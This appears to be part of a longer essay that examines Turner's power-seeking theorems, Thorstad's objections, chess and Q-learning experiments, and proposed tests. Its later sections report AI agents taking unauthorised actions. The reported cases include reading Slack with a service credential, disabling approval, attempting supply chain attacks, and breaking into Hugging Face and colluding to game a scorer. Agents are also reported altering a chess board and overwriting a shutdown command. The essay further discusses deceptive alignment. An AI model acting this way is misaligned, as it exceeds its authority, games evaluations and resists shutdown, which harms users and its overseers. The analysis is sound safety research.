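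One reader suggested comparing power-seeking objectives with the ones people want, instead of with all objectives that don't seek power. Suppose that the simplest objective of any kind is 20 bits shorter than the simplest one that captures human wishes, and that relabelling adds 15 bits. The simplest power-seeking objective is then at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest one that captures human wishes, which makes it at least 32 times as likely. Turner found the conclusion plausible but wasn't sure the argument worked. He observed that the simplest objective is probably one that gives every outcome the same value, and relabelling it changes nothing. Having to describe the environment is also a problem, because the margin disappears if relabelling adds 20 bits. The comparison is still sensible, since human wishes may well take far more than 20 extra bits to describe.

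### How the list of outcomes changes the count

Even if every objective had the same weight, the result would depend on what counts as a separate outcome. Turner also used a smaller version of the webcam example, with a four-pixel picture and the same 50 steps. The table compares flipping the first pixel, which kills the agent, with flipping the second.

| What an objective can tell apart | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Guaranteed majority for survival |
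|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of pictures | 1 | 4^49, about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 to one |
| The final picture, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 16 | 16 to one |
| Every sequence of actions and pictures | 4^49 | 4^49 | none |
| Only whether the agent is alive | 1 | 1 | none |

The agent, its camera and its moves are the same in every row. The first three rows quantify Turner's ranking of the three kinds of objective, and the fourth uses his dead-or-alive feature.

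Even the figure of 16 depends on Turner's choice to count all 16 patterns of four pixels as possible endings. If the agent starts with a blank picture and must flip exactly one pixel at every step, it always finishes with an even number of lit pixels. It can then reach only eight of the patterns, and the majority falls to eight to one.

If we gave equal weight to every ordering of values over the outcomes in each row, the chance that the agent preferred the fatal move would be about 1 in 3 × 10^29, 1 in 17, 1 in 2 and 1 in 2, respectively. These can't all be right for one agent. A small change to the equipment can also change which row applies. If a designer displayed the agent's last action in a corner of the picture, the first row's majority would disappear, as it does when the environment keeps a log of past actions.

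Randomness can have a similar effect. One reader imagined a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. Dying at once always leads to the same final screen, but a surviving player can't be certain of any particular one, because the screen records where the ghosts are and no strategy controls that. Relabelling outcomes can't make a certain outcome uncertain, so the outcomes of surviving contain no copy of the outcome of dying, and the theorem doesn't show that most objectives favour survival. If the list of outcomes left out the ghosts' positions, a skilful player might be able to reach several different results with certainty, and the outcomes of surviving might then contain such copies.

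Turner answered a similar worry, covered in the discussion of the coding agent, by saying that the designer's encoding fixes which states exist. The encoding determines which outcomes an objective could value differently, but not which ones an agent's goal does value differently. An agent that only wants the picture to end up blank assigns the same value to every sequence that ends that way, however many sequences its camera can record.

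### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland, which could be harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. A Dreamland would be easy to add to the four-pixel world. Suppose that a dead agent keeps a scratch memory of 14 bits, which it can set however it likes and which affects nothing else. The memory has 16,384 settings, or 1,024 for each of the 16 final pictures that Turner counted. The same counting method that favoured survival 16 to one now gives the opposite result, with at least 1,024 out of every 1,025 objectives in each orbit favouring death, leaving ties aside.

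This sharpens Thorstad's dilemma. Either less than two bytes of memory would make most agents accept retirement, or a sophisticated agent would value the memory's settings about equally, as he is inclined to think. In the second case, the number of states is also weak evidence about shutdown.

A defender of the theorems could answer that many goals depend on differences in the world outside Dreamland, such as whether a disease is cured, while few depend on the settings of a useless memory. I think most people would accept this, but it is a claim about the content of the goals. We would have to know which differences matter to the agent before counting objectives, and for an assigned task that is most of what we wanted to find out.

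### Values that an agent has learned

Thorstad's other objection applies even if everyone agrees on the list of outcomes. He considers an agent that assigns the values 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1 to eight states, the first of which is shutdown, so it prefers to shut down. Swapping the 3 with the last 1 makes it prefer to go right, and swapping the 3 with the first 2 makes it prefer to go left. But the agent acts on its own values, not on permuted versions of them. The permuted versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, which would make its acceptance of shutdown a matter of luck.

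Thorstad doubts that counting objectives shows how likely they are in agents that learn their values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone might say that he could easily have had the reverse values with other parents, genes and upbringing. He replies that some people may have such values, but it isn't mere luck that he doesn't. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives four outcomes and 24 ways to assign the values, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. With 99 possible crimes, the share would be 99 per cent, yet he would be no more likely to commit one.

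The example is persuasive partly because most of us have met many people and seen few robberies, which is good evidence that the permuted values are rare. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to learn, even from imperfect training data, that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but he offers no comparable record for such agents. In his 2024 working paper, he distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. He cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, and he allows that someone could argue that a superintelligent system would understand moral reasons without being moved by them. He objects that the theorems assume this without an argument for it.

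In the working paper, Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Turner and colleagues show that any desirable reward function has many undesirable relabellings. Thorstad argues that this shows at most that designers should use some judgment, because we want to know what will happen given the choices they actually make. The number of bad reward functions doesn't show that choosing a good one is hard, though it may be.

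Even with better weights, an agent could find power useful and still decline to take it. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The theorems concern optimal choices under a complete objective, so that objective would have to include an agent's scruples, and a relabelling would rearrange them along with everything else.

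### More ways to go wrong

Turner's best argument for taking the count seriously is that objectives are easy to get wrong. In the essay with the Minesweeper analogy, he wrote that the environment often allows many more ways to misspecify an objective so that it favours power than ways to specify one that doesn't. He later attributed the difficulty to retargetability, because a procedure that can be steered to almost any outcome by changing its objective is also easy to steer to a wrong one. If we know little about which mistake a developer will make, it seems reasonable to expect a common kind rather than a rare one.

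How much the count adds depends on how mistakes happen. Suppose a developer wants an agent to accept shutdown, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent ends up with a random relabelling of the intended objective. If B contains three copies of A, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is at least 3.75 per cent, ignoring ties. With 99 copies it is at least 4.95 per cent, and with 10^196 copies it is almost exactly 5 per cent. However many copies there are, the chance can't exceed 5 per cent, and that limit comes from what we know about developers and training.

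The number of ways to go wrong matters much more if each has its own risk. If an objective has 10 parts and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent. With 100 parts, it is about 63 per cent. The crimes in Thorstad's example aren't independent like this, because a single disposition, such as concern for the old lady, rules out all of them. So Turner and Thorstad may both be right about different objectives. A long list of separately weighted rewards can be wrong in many independent places, while a general concern for what the user wants might cover cases that nobody listed. If that general concern were wrong, though, many things could go wrong together.

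The recorded mistakes don't look like random relabellings. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves, and where there were many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Both mistaken goals are close to the intended ones. Such a goal can still favour power, since an agent that wants ever more keys has a reason to seek access to them, but we learn this by examining that particular goal, not by counting the goals in its orbit. Thorstad accepts that such errors will occur and sometimes go unnoticed, but argues that they are far smaller than an error that would lead a system to disempower humanity, and that many of the examples come from very simple systems.

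According to a note on the essay, Turner stopped endorsing it in 2024. He still considers its technical explanations correct, but thinks its speculation seems wrong. His example is deceptive alignment, in which a system with unwanted goals behaves well to avoid correction. The essay had suggested that this would be prevalent because such a system has many more reasons to lie than to tell the truth.

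Another reply to Thorstad is based on the goals that training leaves open. Where training has settled nothing about shutdown, the agent may have no learned disposition that rules out permuted versions of its goal, and these versions fit its past behaviour as well as the original does. But evidence doesn't change the relative odds of two goals that explain it equally well. If a simplicity prior made one goal a million times likelier than the other before training, it is still a million times likelier afterwards. So we can use this reply to identify which objectives remain possible, but we still need their probabilities.

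### Evidence that would fix the weights

For assigned tasks, the weights are frequencies that someone could look up without a theory of permutations. A firm's order book shows how often it orders 1 unit and how often it orders 9, and a developer's logs show how many coding requests call for administrator rights. The records would not cover tasks that people start to assign only once systems become more capable, and extra power could be most useful for those tasks.

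When an AI system learns its goals in training, a developer could train many copies on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and then put every copy in a new situation where it could gain power. The share that gained power would be an estimate of how likely that outcome is, and nobody would have to list the possible outcomes. Changing the training method or the kind of situation could change the estimate.

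Researchers could find out which outcomes belong on the list by having a system choose between two outcomes that differ in one respect, such as two uses of the same administrator rights. If the system never gave up anything to get one instead of the other, the two should count as one outcome for that system, even if they look different in the logs.

A further experiment could test Turner's count against Thorstad's objection by varying the number of uses for extra access while keeping the training the same. If permuted goals were equally likely, at least 50, 75 and 90 per cent of systems with one, three and nine distinguishable uses would take the access, provided that taking it carried no penalty and ties were rare. If Thorstad is right, extra uses should make little difference, just as a longer list of crimes he could commit doesn't make him more likely to commit one. With 100 trained systems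 in each group, chance would typically move each share by 5 percentage points or less, so the two predictions would be easy to tell apart.

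## What experiments and trained systems show

Researchers have studied symmetric families of objectives in chess and other artificial settings, where they can draw scores or rewards at random. Studies of language-model agents have instead measured behavior on assigned tasks.

### Chess with random scores

Beal and Smith (1994) reported the experiment with random scores in *Random Evaluations in Chess*. Their programs chose the move that led to the best score the opponent couldn't prevent. A program that looked ahead one ply (one move by one side) played at random, but play became stronger very quickly as the programs looked further ahead.

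Part of that improvement could come simply from deeper search finding more checkmates. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, Beal and Smith controlled for this with an opponent that searched to the same depth and recognised checkmate, but scored every unfinished position as zero and broke ties at random. The control was a very weak player, but at five plies it won all 100 games against a program that moved at random. A program using random scores therefore had to beat the control to show that the scores themselves helped.

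They also tested a program that added a random number worth less than a pawn to the total value of the pieces on the board, against an opponent that counted only the value of the pieces. When both programs searched five plies ahead, the one with the random number scored 63 per cent. It scored 97 per cent when both also followed sequences of captures to the end before counting.

Levene and Fenner explained the effect mathematically in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. Suppose the program looks two plies ahead and must choose between a move that leaves the opponent one reply and a move that leaves two. The three resulting positions get independent random scores, and the program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lower score. The program then prefers the move that leaves two replies only if the single reply has the lowest score of the three, which happens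 a third of the time. It chooses the more restrictive move the other two-thirds of the time.

The program's own later choices have the opposite effect. Suppose the opponent has only one reply to either of two moves. If the program can then choose among three positions after the first move but has only one after the second, the highest of the four scores is among the three 75 per cent of the time.

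Counting reachable positions would give the wrong prediction in the first case, where the program favors the move that leads to fewer of them. The copying argument in the power-seeking theorems assumes an agent that chooses from a fixed menu of lotteries, whereas the result of a chess move depends on an opponent who is assumed to work against the program's scores. The theorems therefore don't directly predict the chess result, although both rely on the advantage of having more chances at a high score.

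Levene and Fenner proved that the program is at least as likely to choose one move as another if the first never leaves the opponent more options, or the program fewer, at any later turn within the search. They also showed that looking further ahead doesn't always help. If every position had the same number of moves, the program would be equally likely to choose any move. Similarly, Turner's objectives over actions and observations produce no tendency because every first action leaves the same number of histories.

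In *An Answer*, a published exchange of letters (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), Beal expected the same effect in essentially all games that people like to play, with a possible exception for Go. He had not run the experiment, but he thought random scores might give no advantage in Go unless the program also counted captured stones, because the number of available moves falls steadily as the board fills and is the same for both players.

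The chess programs did not learn, and Levene and Fenner's model draws new random scores for each search, so a program has no lasting goal. Beal and Smith measured games won, which is only indirect evidence of how many options the winner kept open.

### Random rewards in gridworlds and Q-learning

A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. One online series of simulations calculated Turner's measure of power for each square on such boards by averaging over randomly drawn rewards. In a maze, an agent with a short planning horizon had the most power at local junctions.

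A position's power depends on the horizon. For example, suppose an agent on a three-by-three board can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right, and each square's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the discount rate is close to 0, only the next step counts. The agent can choose among three squares from a corner, four from the middle of a side and five from the centre, so the powers are 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. If the discount rate is close to 1, the agent can walk to the best square and stay there, so every square has a power of about 9/10.

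These calculations give the value of a position to an agent that already acts optimally. In his 2021 essay on retargetability, Turner worked through a case in which an agent learns. The agent has three actions, Up, Right and Down, and one of them earns 1 while the others earn 0. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value, and it explores with probability ε, as in Turner and Tadepalli's five-action example. After 100 steps, the chance that it has never tried the rewarded action is

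(2/3) × (1 − ε/2)^99.

At ε = 0.1, the trained agent picks the rewarded action about 99.6 per cent of the time and each of the other two about 0.2 per cent. Swapping the rewards of Down and Right exchanges their percentages exactly. One of the three possible rewards trains agents to go Down and the other two train them to go Up or Right, a two-to-one majority. After only 10 steps, the agent would pick the rewarded action 58 per cent of the time, but the majority would still be two to one.

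Turner derived a general criterion from such cases. Let f(X | u) be the probability that an agent trained on objective u ends up in the set of outcomes X, and let φ be one of the n swaps that carry A onto separate parts of B. The criterion requires that

f(A | u) ≤ f(φ·A | φ·u)

for every objective in the family and every one of the swaps. In words, training on the swapped objective must lead to the swapped outcomes at least as often as training on the original led to A. If this holds over a family closed under permutation, then in every orbit at least n times as many objectives train agents that favour B as train agents that favour A.

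He also gave a case in which it fails. The agent has a trillion actions, two of which lead to Right, while the rest are split evenly between Up and Down. In 100 steps, it has less than 2 chances in 10 billion of trying Right, so when Right holds the reward, the agent ends up at Up or Down, each about half the time. Trained agents are more likely to end at Down than at Right under all three rewards, so moving the reward from Down to Right doesn't make Right the more likely of the two. Unlimited training would remove the problem, because this kind of Q-learning eventually finds the best action.

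### What agents do on assigned tasks

Researchers who study language-model agents mostly measure how often an agent goes beyond what its user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on ordinary requests that they could complete without overstepping. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark as 500 scenarios, run about 7,500 times in total on four agent products and six underlying models. When the researchers deleted the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do, the share of runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took unrequested actions rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. The increase was between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points for every model they could compare.

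The survey interprets this to mean that the agent matches its behaviour to a sentence about scope and doesn't infer the limits from the task. That may be right, but deleting the sentence also makes it less clear what the user would accept. Either way, changing the wording had a large effect even though the task stayed the same.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found similar behaviour in office work, giving 11 models 201 tasks each. The models reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, and in 15.2 per cent they changed something without authorisation. Unclear instructions account for much of this, because the models often acted when they should have asked. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of the successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

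*ScopeBench* (2026) ran 30 tasks in two versions, with and without stated boundaries. Automatic checks found violations in 4.4 to 32.2 per cent of the runs with stated boundaries, depending on the model. When a judge also reviewed whole runs, the range rose to 13.3 to 65.6 per cent, so the measured rate depends heavily on how thorough the review is. Success rates ranged from 12.2 to 81.1 per cent, and a model's ability did not determine how well it respected the boundaries.

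Most of these violations are small, and few would count as gaining power. Some incidents that OpenAI flagged in its own work come closer. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on 54,218 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the security company Socket, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour (about 6 per 10,000 tasks) and Sol received 73 (about 13 per 10,000). In one flagged case, Astra used a service's credential to read Slack messages. In another, it set up an automation with every action enabled and approval switched off. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it had fewer flags overall.

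Socket also warns that these results don't show that Astra will respect its scope in every setting. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra attempted supply chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software. Such attacks reach victims through software they rely on.

UK AISI reviewed 122 runs from an earlier set of its cyber evaluations, which had real consequences, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took two, in one of its 35. OpenAI reports that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Sol took its two actions while trying to find a way into its assigned network. According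 to IT Brief UK, the institute explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective.

The largest incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the joint inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The incident involved about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat on the evaluation, and they then worked together for days to make the scorer accept it.

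About 700 agents took part in the attack in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The Decoder initially reported OpenAI's account that the agents had wanted to steal solutions. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents' motives are hard to establish because the investigators relied partly on transcripts, and 7 per cent of those they examined were spoofs. METR has since asked AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them.

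The agents gained access they were not supposed to have, but apparently to improve their score. This fits METR (2026), which had concluded in June, before the incident, that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

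### Why these cases don't test the theorems

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, links the theory of power-seeking to averages over all possible reward functions, then describes how experimenters measure power-seeking. In one experiment, agents playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models partway through a set of maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command. Both experiments gave the agent one instruction and recorded what it did, without averaging over objectives.

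A result of this kind can't contradict a theorem about orbits, because it concerns only one member of an orbit and doesn't show how many of the others favor power-seeking.

Adding agents doesn't help either. The 1,200 agents in July were working on the same evaluation, so they repeat one kind of objective. Testing 11 models on a task changes how the decision is made but not the objective. The 201 office tasks vary the objective, but averaging over different jobs isn't the same as counting over relabelled versions of one job.

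The July incident is better evidence for the argument that power can be useful for a particular task. Access to other computers could help an agent raise its score, and hundreds of agents took that access. Thorstad thinks the stronger claim, that advanced systems will be catastrophically hard to shut down, needs substantially more empirical evidence.

### A direct test

To test the theorems, a researcher would hold the environment and training method fixed and vary the objective. She would decide which endings count as gaining power, then choose a family of realistic objectives and write down their relabelled versions. For each objective, she would train many agents and record the share that gained power.

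Suppose the environment is the firm's server in the coding example. One realistic objective slightly penalises administrator rights, and three partner objectives each slightly reward one use of them. The following results are invented.

| Objective | Agents trained | Took the rights for the rewarded use | Finished without the rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | none rewarded | 95 |
| Partner 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
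| Partner 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Partner 3 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Turner's criterion compares the 95 with the three partners' 90, 90 and 20. With 100 agents in each group, the gap of 5 could easily be chance, but the third partner clearly fails, perhaps because agents seldom discover that use during training. Two objectives then favour power and two don't, whereas perfect retargeting would have given three to one. The only realistic objective doesn't favour power. A researcher would have to report both the count for all objectives, to show whether the tendency appears in trained agents, and the count for realistic ones, to show whether it matters for the tasks people assign.

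An easier version of the test would change the agent's instructions without retraining it. Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows this, since any setting that steers a decision can serve as the objective. Relabelling the instructions can't move an agent from A to B if it edits a file when asked but declines when the edit requires rights nobody gave it. The test would show how often such refusals block the swap. *Overeager Coding Agents* ran roughly half of this test, deleting the statement of authorisation but not changing which outcome the user wanted.

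Some practical problems would remain. Designers often add intermediate rewards to guide learning, and Turner pointed out that these may help less with a swapped objective than with the original. He also raised the possibility that trained agents could pretend not to be retargetable so that people would deploy them. Rare behaviour takes many runs to detect. At Astra's rate of about 6 serious flags per 10,000 tasks, a researcher would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing none in 100 runs, and would need about 4,800 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

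Turner called his criterion testable in 2021, but no one appears to have published a test that trains agents on a realistic family of objectives and on its relabelled versions. Beal and Smith varied the objective without any learning, and Turner calculated his Q-learning result for three actions by hand. In CoinRun, the experimenters moved the coin after training but did not change the reward. Turner and Tadepalli analysed Montezuma's Revenge without training any agents. Swapping the weights of the key and the sword in that game would be a natural first experiment.
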